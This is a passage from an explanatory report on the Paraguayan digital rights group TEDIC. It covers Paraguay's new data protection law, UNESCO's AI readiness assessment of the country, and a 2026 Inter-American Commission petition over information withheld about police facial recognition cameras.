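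Paraguay did much better in the Global Data Barometer, a study of data for the public good. Sequera wrote the chapter on Paraguay with Giuliana Galli. The country scored 51.94 and ranked tenth of 26 in the region, according to TEDIC. The two results don't conflict, because a government can publish plenty of procurement data and still have no rules for its algorithms.

TEDIC belonged to a coalition campaigning for a data law, so it was not a neutral observer, but nobody disputed that the law was missing. The bill had been before Congress since 2021. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in May 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version on 6 August that included most of the articles the coalition had proposed. The senators deleted Article 24, on access to public information about public officials, against the coalition's wishes. Congress gave the bill final approval in November.

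Law 7593/2025 removes the main defect that TEDIC identified in both the EmpleaPY study and the index. Once it is fully in force, a ministry planning a similar tool will have to comply with a general data protection law, and there should be a supervisory authority to check that it does. TEDIC calls the law imperfect and still wants that authority to be independent. Data protection also addresses only part of the problem, because a tool can process jobseekers' data lawfully and still rank them badly.

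### UNESCO's assessment of Paraguay

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Under this non-binding text, states should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system and should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. In a 2023 submission, Al Sur called it "a key reference" and urged governments to build further agreements on it.

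Governments differ widely in their capacity to carry out such a text, so member states asked for a way to assess their own. UNESCO launched the Readiness Assessment Methodology in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), an early country report, describes it as a questionnaire on a country's laws, institutions, culture, society and skills, followed by a written analysis. Individual systems are covered by a separate tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, so a country could do well on readiness even if its police cameras kept misidentifying people.

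In Paraguay, the technology ministry, MITIC, and the national science council, CONACYT, asked UNESCO for help with an assessment in 2024. According to TEDIC, consultations ran from August to November that year and involved 88 stakeholders. Elsewhere in the same account, TEDIC refers to more than 50 active participants. A group from government, business, universities and civil society reviewed each stage. UNESCO, MITIC and CONACYT presented the report on 28 November 2025.

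TEDIC had a much larger part in this than most participants. Its director, Sequera, led the research and coordinated a team of three: Mariela Cuevas (TEDIC's executive manager), Antonia Bogado and Diana García. UNESCO's staff gave technical support and comments. Yet in an article on an Inter-American Commission hearing in early 2025, TEDIC described itself only as "interested in accompanying the process".

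The team made ten policy recommendations. The main ones were:

- a comprehensive data protection law
- a national AI strategy drawn up with government, business, academia and civil society
- digital inclusion in rural and indigenous communities, with the use of Guaraní
- more research, technical training and updated school and university curricula

The first of these closely matches what TEDIC had demanded for years, but the assessment can have had little influence on the law. The researchers finished in August 2025, the month the Senate passed its version, and Congress completed the law before the report was launched. The strategy is a better test of the assessment's influence, because Paraguay did not have one. Two AI bills were also before Congress when the research ended. The team wanted legislators to connect them with rules on data protection and transparency and with studies of AI's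 effects on employment and surveillance. Al Sur had similarly pointed out that Colombia failed to link AI frameworks with existing law.

Despite Sequera's role, the report is not a statement of TEDIC's views. For example, it counts the National Cybersecurity Strategy for 2025–2028 among Paraguay's recent achievements, although TEDIC had publicly complained in June 2025 that the strategy lacked strong policies on digital education and did not specify how civil society would take part. The government also helped prepare the report, and UNESCO is one of TEDIC's donors, so none of the three was a fully independent assessor of Paraguay. TEDIC's account includes an optimistic passage about how well regulation and innovation go together, but attributes that view to "we … at UNESCO", which suggests that UNESCO supplied the wording.

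Sequera has had a second role at UNESCO since April 2025, as a member of AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network that helps more than 50 countries develop AI policies. TEDIC has not said which countries she has advised.

There is little evidence of other input to UNESCO. TEDIC has published an article about UNESCO's guidelines for regulating digital platforms, but this does not show that it helped draft them. Al Sur sent its endorsement of the AI Recommendation to the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, not to UNESCO.

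## What has TEDIC brought to the Inter-American human rights system?

TEDIC has used the Inter-American system in two main ways. In 2025 it helped write non-binding recommendations on AI for the Inter-American Commission. In June 2026 it and three partners filed a petition with the Commission accusing Paraguay of withholding information about its facial recognition cameras. The petition is only an accusation so far, but it could eventually lead to a binding court order.

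### The Commission, the Rapporteur and the Court

The governments of the Organization of American States elect the Commission's seven members, but the members serve as independent experts. The Commission appoints a Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression, whose subject includes access to public information. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, a separate body in Costa Rica, applies the American Convention on Human Rights, which Paraguay ratified in 1989. The Court's judgments bind states that accept its jurisdiction, including Paraguay. Only the Commission or a state can bring a case there, not a private person.

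At a hearing, organisations and governments speak to the commissioners, who can comment and ask questions but do not issue rulings. Governments may choose not to attend. The Commission (CIDH, from its Spanish initials) recorded that Cuba sent nobody to a hearing on detained activists, where the commissioners could do little more than call for the prisoners' release.

In a consultation, the Rapporteur collects written answers to a questionnaire, usually for a report. RELE-CIDH's *Questionário de consulta sobre ações judiciais estratégicas contra a participação pública*, on lawsuits meant to silence critics, lists the typical aims of assessing the problem, collecting the relevant legal standards and finding good practices. The resulting report does not bind states, but lawyers and judges may cite it.

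A petition is a complaint that a state has violated a particular person's rights, and resolving one usually takes years. The Commission checks the formal requirements, sends the petition to the government for a reply and decides whether it is admissible. If it is, the Commission then decides whether the state broke the Convention. If it finds a violation, it recommends remedies, and it can take the case to the Court if the state does not comply.

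### The hearing on AI and what followed

On 7 March 2025, the Commission held a regional hearing on AI and human rights, which it had called on its own initiative. TEDIC attended as an observer and did not give evidence. According to TEDIC, participants discussed opaque algorithms and discriminatory bias, and stressed that states could strengthen their laws on data protection, cybersecurity and transparency and did not need entirely new rules. Al Sur, however, had asked for binding regulation of AI two years earlier. At the time of the hearing, Paraguay still had no general data protection law to strengthen.

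After the hearing, Derechos Digitales led the joint submission to the Commission by 17 organisations. TEDIC says it contributed expertise and helped to develop the recommendations, but does not say which ones it worked on.

In most of their requests, the 17 organisations asked the Commission to develop standards that states could apply. The central request is for a human rights impact assessment that covers an AI system from design to operation, with checks for racial and ethnic bias before a state starts using it. The organisations also wanted independent audits of automated systems in the public sector, and a say for the people those systems affect, including marginalised racial and ethnic groups. They asked that anyone whose rights an AI system violates be able to appeal, have a human review the decision and obtain compensation.

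They asked the Commission to require states to publish regularly updated information on the AI systems they adopt, test and evaluate, including those they have withdrawn. This would help researchers, who otherwise have to piece this information together from procurement records. Information on withdrawn systems would be especially useful because a government considering a similar purchase could learn why the earlier one failed.

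The submission relies heavily on UN documents, and TEDIC's summary overstates their legal force. For example, A/HRC/51/17 is a report by the UN human rights office, but the summary describes it as a General Assembly resolution that places an obligation on states. The report is a respectable authority for impact assessments, but a government does not breach a treaty merely by ignoring it. This helps to explain why the organisations wanted the Commission to write its own standards, which petitioners could cite alongside the Convention.

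ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sent a separate technical submission (2025) on what states should consider, from first deciding whether an algorithmic system is suitable to evaluating its results. EFF later became TEDIC's partner in the petition.

In August 2025, CELE, the Buenos Aires member of Al Sur, published *Aportación Conjunta de Organizaciones de la Sociedad Civil y Academia* (2025), a joint text on technology and human rights by civil society and academic organisations. It is addressed to the governments preparing the Tenth Summit of the Americas, then planned for that December in the Dominican Republic. The fact that CELE published it does not make it an Al Sur text or show that TEDIC signed it.

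The Rapporteur then held a consultation on AI and human rights in the Americas. At least three members of Al Sur answered in their own names rather than the consortium's, and none of the three was TEDIC. Derechos Digitales' *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) and CELE's *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026) are both dated 2 March 2026. R3D, the Mexican member, answered five of the questions and described problems with the Mexican state's use of AI.

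Pedro Vaca was Rapporteur at the 2025 hearing, and the selection of his successor was under way in 2026. OBSERVACOM's *Convocatoria para el cargo de Relator/a Especial para la Libertad de Expresión* (2026) is a letter about choosing the next Rapporteur, which a group of organisations sent to all seven commissioners on 30 March 2026. *Informe Preliminar del Panel Independiente para Evaluar Candidaturas* (Botero Marino, Cantón and Salazar, 2026) reported that in late August an independent panel was still assessing candidates. The choice matters to TEDIC because the petition relies on reports from the Rapporteur's office for much of its argument about surveillance.

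### From a request to a refusal

The petition grew out of an access-to-information request that Maricarmen Sequera, TEDIC's director, made on 8 April 2019. EFF's *Acceso a la información sobre tecnologías de vigilancia estatal* (2026), the full text of the petition, reproduces the request. Sequera asked the interior ministry for a description of the facial recognition system, its rules for handling personal data, a map of the cameras and the plans for expansion. She asked 11 more detailed questions about data handling, including which companies could see the data, how long the police would keep it, how often the software wrongly accepted or rejected a match, and whether anyone had studied the effects on human rights.

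The ministry answered on 26 April. It sent links to tender documents in response to the requests for the description and the expansion plans, but refused to release the map or anything about personal data, saying this was "reserved" security information. The police commander issued a similar refusal four days later.

Paraguay's 2014 law on access to information, Law 5282, lets anyone challenge a refused information request in court. The law does not set out a procedure, so in 2015 the Supreme Court told judges to use the one for *amparo*, an urgent action to protect constitutional rights. Much of the trouble that followed arose because an *amparo* claimant normally has to show serious personal harm and urgency, while a person who requests public information does not have to give a reason.

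Sequera sued on 22 July 2019, and a criminal court judge rejected the claim ten days later. She argued that the state had a duty to answer clearly because the case concerned how security agencies handled the population's personal data (Poder Judicial de Paraguay, 2019). The judge acknowledged that the ministry had not named a law that made the information secret, but still ruled in its favour, partly because the police are responsible for internal security. On 28 August, an appeal court treated her claim as an ordinary *amparo* and upheld the decision because she had not shown personal harm or urgency.

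She then took the case to the Supreme Court. Its constitutional chamber admitted her challenge in October 2020 and decided it on 7 August 2024. The judges annulled the appeal ruling as arbitrary because the lower court had confused the two kinds of action. They did not decide whether the ministry had to release the information, and sent the case to another appeal chamber. TEDIC's *Landmark court ruling in Paraguay on access to information* presented this as a new opportunity for a favourable judgment.

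The new chamber ruled against Sequera on 17 December 2025. Despite the Supreme Court's decision, the chamber's judges again criticised her for using the wrong kind of action, and also for not explaining why she wanted the information. They then weighed her right to information against other people's rights to life, assembly and free movement, and decided that those rights should prevail because they belonged to more people, whereas the right to information was hers alone. This reasoning is weak, because everyone who walks past the cameras has an interest in the answers to Sequera's request.

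### Does security justify the secrecy?

The police's legal adviser compared releasing the information to publishing the plans of a prison. In 2025, the appeal judges said that criminals could plan better if they knew where the cameras were. The argument is plausible for the map, since a robber could choose a street without a camera. A state can reasonably keep some locations secret, at least for a time.

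However, the map was only one part of the request. EFF and the other petitioners object that officials and judges focused on it and never explained why the other answers would be dangerous. It is hard to see how a criminal could exploit knowing how long police keep images or that nobody carried out an impact assessment. Details of the software might help someone deceive it, but the authorities would have to make that case for each one. They could also have released part of the information or set conditions on its use.

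Paraguay's own rules require this kind of reasoning. Under a 2015 decree, an authority can refuse a request only if a law expressly makes the information secret. The authority must also prove that disclosure could cause substantial harm and that the harm would outweigh the public interest. The police adviser quoted the test in 2019 but did not apply it to the individual questions.

The authorities did cite a rule in the law on the police emergency system, under which the director of the emergency centre may release information from its records only on a judge's order. The petitioners say this rule does not expressly classify the documents Sequera wanted. The rule is also a weak defence because it lets judges order disclosure, which is what Sequera was asking a judge to do.

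The state also argued that the National Defence Council had discussed and approved the system, and that a law makes the Council's deliberations secret. But holding a meeting in secret does not automatically make every fact discussed there secret. If it did, a government could hide any purchase by putting it on the Council's agenda.

The police have since released some information by other routes, including camera counts in April 2024, after TEDIC won an appeal in a different case. The counts do not include the information Sequera asked for about personal data, but their release makes it harder to argue that everything about the system has to remain secret.

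### What the petition claims

TEDIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Justice and International Law (CEJIL) and Federico Legal, one of Sequera's lawyers since 2019, signed the petition on 19 June 2026. CEJIL specialises in cases before the Inter-American system. The alleged victim is Sequera herself, because the Convention protects human beings and not organisations. Al Sur is not a petitioner, but the petition cites a 2025 Al Sur report on surveillance technology and its suppliers, as well as TEDIC's own studies of facial recognition. The petition repeats an error from these sources by including a contract that went to another company, Proseco, in its total for TSV's camera contracts. The legal argument does not depend on that figure.

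The petitioners claim violations of four articles of the Convention:

| Article | Right | Alleged violation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Freedom of expression, including access to information | Paraguay withheld the information without a clear legal basis or proof that secrecy was necessary |
| 11 | Private life | Sequera could not find out how the state handled data about people's faces |
| 8 | A fair hearing within a reasonable time | The decisions lacked adequate reasons and the case took more than six years |
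| 25 | An effective judicial remedy | The courts did not properly review the refusal, and the law provided no suitable procedure |

The Article 13 claim looks strongest. In *Claude Reyes v. Chile* (2006), the Inter-American Court held that people can request state information without showing a direct interest in it. Any restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. The Paraguayan appeal judges cited the case in 2025, but only to support the point that restrictions are possible. They also cited a Honduran case, "Palmerola", which the petitioners could not find among the Court's judgments.

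For Article 11, the petitioners rely mainly on *CAJAR v. Colombia*, a 2023 case about Colombian intelligence agencies' surveillance of a lawyers' collective. The Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which means people must have effective ways to find out what personal data the authorities hold about them and how the authorities obtained it. In some circumstances they can also have it corrected or deleted. The Court accepted that states may restrict this right, but only under the same strict conditions that apply to restricting access to public information, and citing national security in general terms is not enough.

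*CAJAR* fits Sequera's case only in part. The Colombian agencies had targeted identifiable people and kept files on them, whereas Sequera has not shown that a camera captured her face or that the police stored it. Paraguay could therefore argue that she has not proved any interference with her private life. She can answer that she needs the withheld information to find out whether either happened. If the Commission accepts that reply, it would extend the reasoning in *CAJAR* to people who live in areas with state cameras but cannot show that the state has watched them.

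The appeal judges had also said that cameras in public places could not affect Sequera's privacy. The petitioners dispute this by citing *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that private life can include what people do in public. The court distinguished watching a street from systematically recording identifiable people there. Its judgments do not bind Paraguay, but the Commission may find the distinction persuasive.

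The complaint about delay is straightforward for most of the period. The first two courts together took little more than a month, so nearly all the lost time came later, at the Supreme Court and the second appeal chamber. The petitioners also blame the 2015 decision to borrow the *amparo* procedure, which they say led several courts to demand proof of urgency or harm. Paraguay has a partial defence because the Supreme Court corrected that interpretation in 2024. But the next appeal chamber repeated the criticism, which suggests that the correction did not work.

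### What the petitioners want

The petitioners want Paraguay to release the information, especially the parts about personal data, and to set aside the decisions that withheld it. They also want compensation, legal costs and publication of the eventual decision in a national news outlet and on government websites.

Other requests would affect people well beyond this case. Paraguay would have to routinely publish information on how it buys, finances and uses surveillance technology, carry out and publish a human rights impact assessment before each purchase, and train officials, judges and prosecutors in the rules on access to information. The 17 organisations had made similar requests about AI in 2025, but as guidance for all states, whereas the petitioners seek specific duties for one. The Commission can only recommend such measures, and a binding order would have to come from the Court.

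### Can the Commission hear the case?

Under Article 46 of the Convention, a person must normally exhaust suitable and effective domestic remedies before turning to the Commission, so that the state has a chance to correct its own mistake. The petitioners say Sequera did this by going through the trial court, the appeal court, the Supreme Court and a second appeal.

Paraguay might reply that Sequera could have brought another constitutional challenge, against the ruling of December 2025. The petition treats that ruling as final and does not discuss a further challenge. Sequera would have a reasonable answer, since her first challenge took years and did not settle whether she could have the information. Article 46 also makes an exception where domestic courts cause an unjustified delay.

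The other important condition is that the petition be filed within six months of the day the person is notified of the final decision. The court notified Sequera's lawyer on 19 December 2025, two days after the ruling, and the petition is dated 19 June 2026, exactly six months later. The petitioners also state that no other international body is considering the case.

They have asked the Commission to process the petition as quickly as possible under a rule that lets it take some cases out of turn. EFF has announced the filing. The Commission would still have to declare the petition admissible and consider the government's reply before deciding whether Paraguay violated Sequera's rights.
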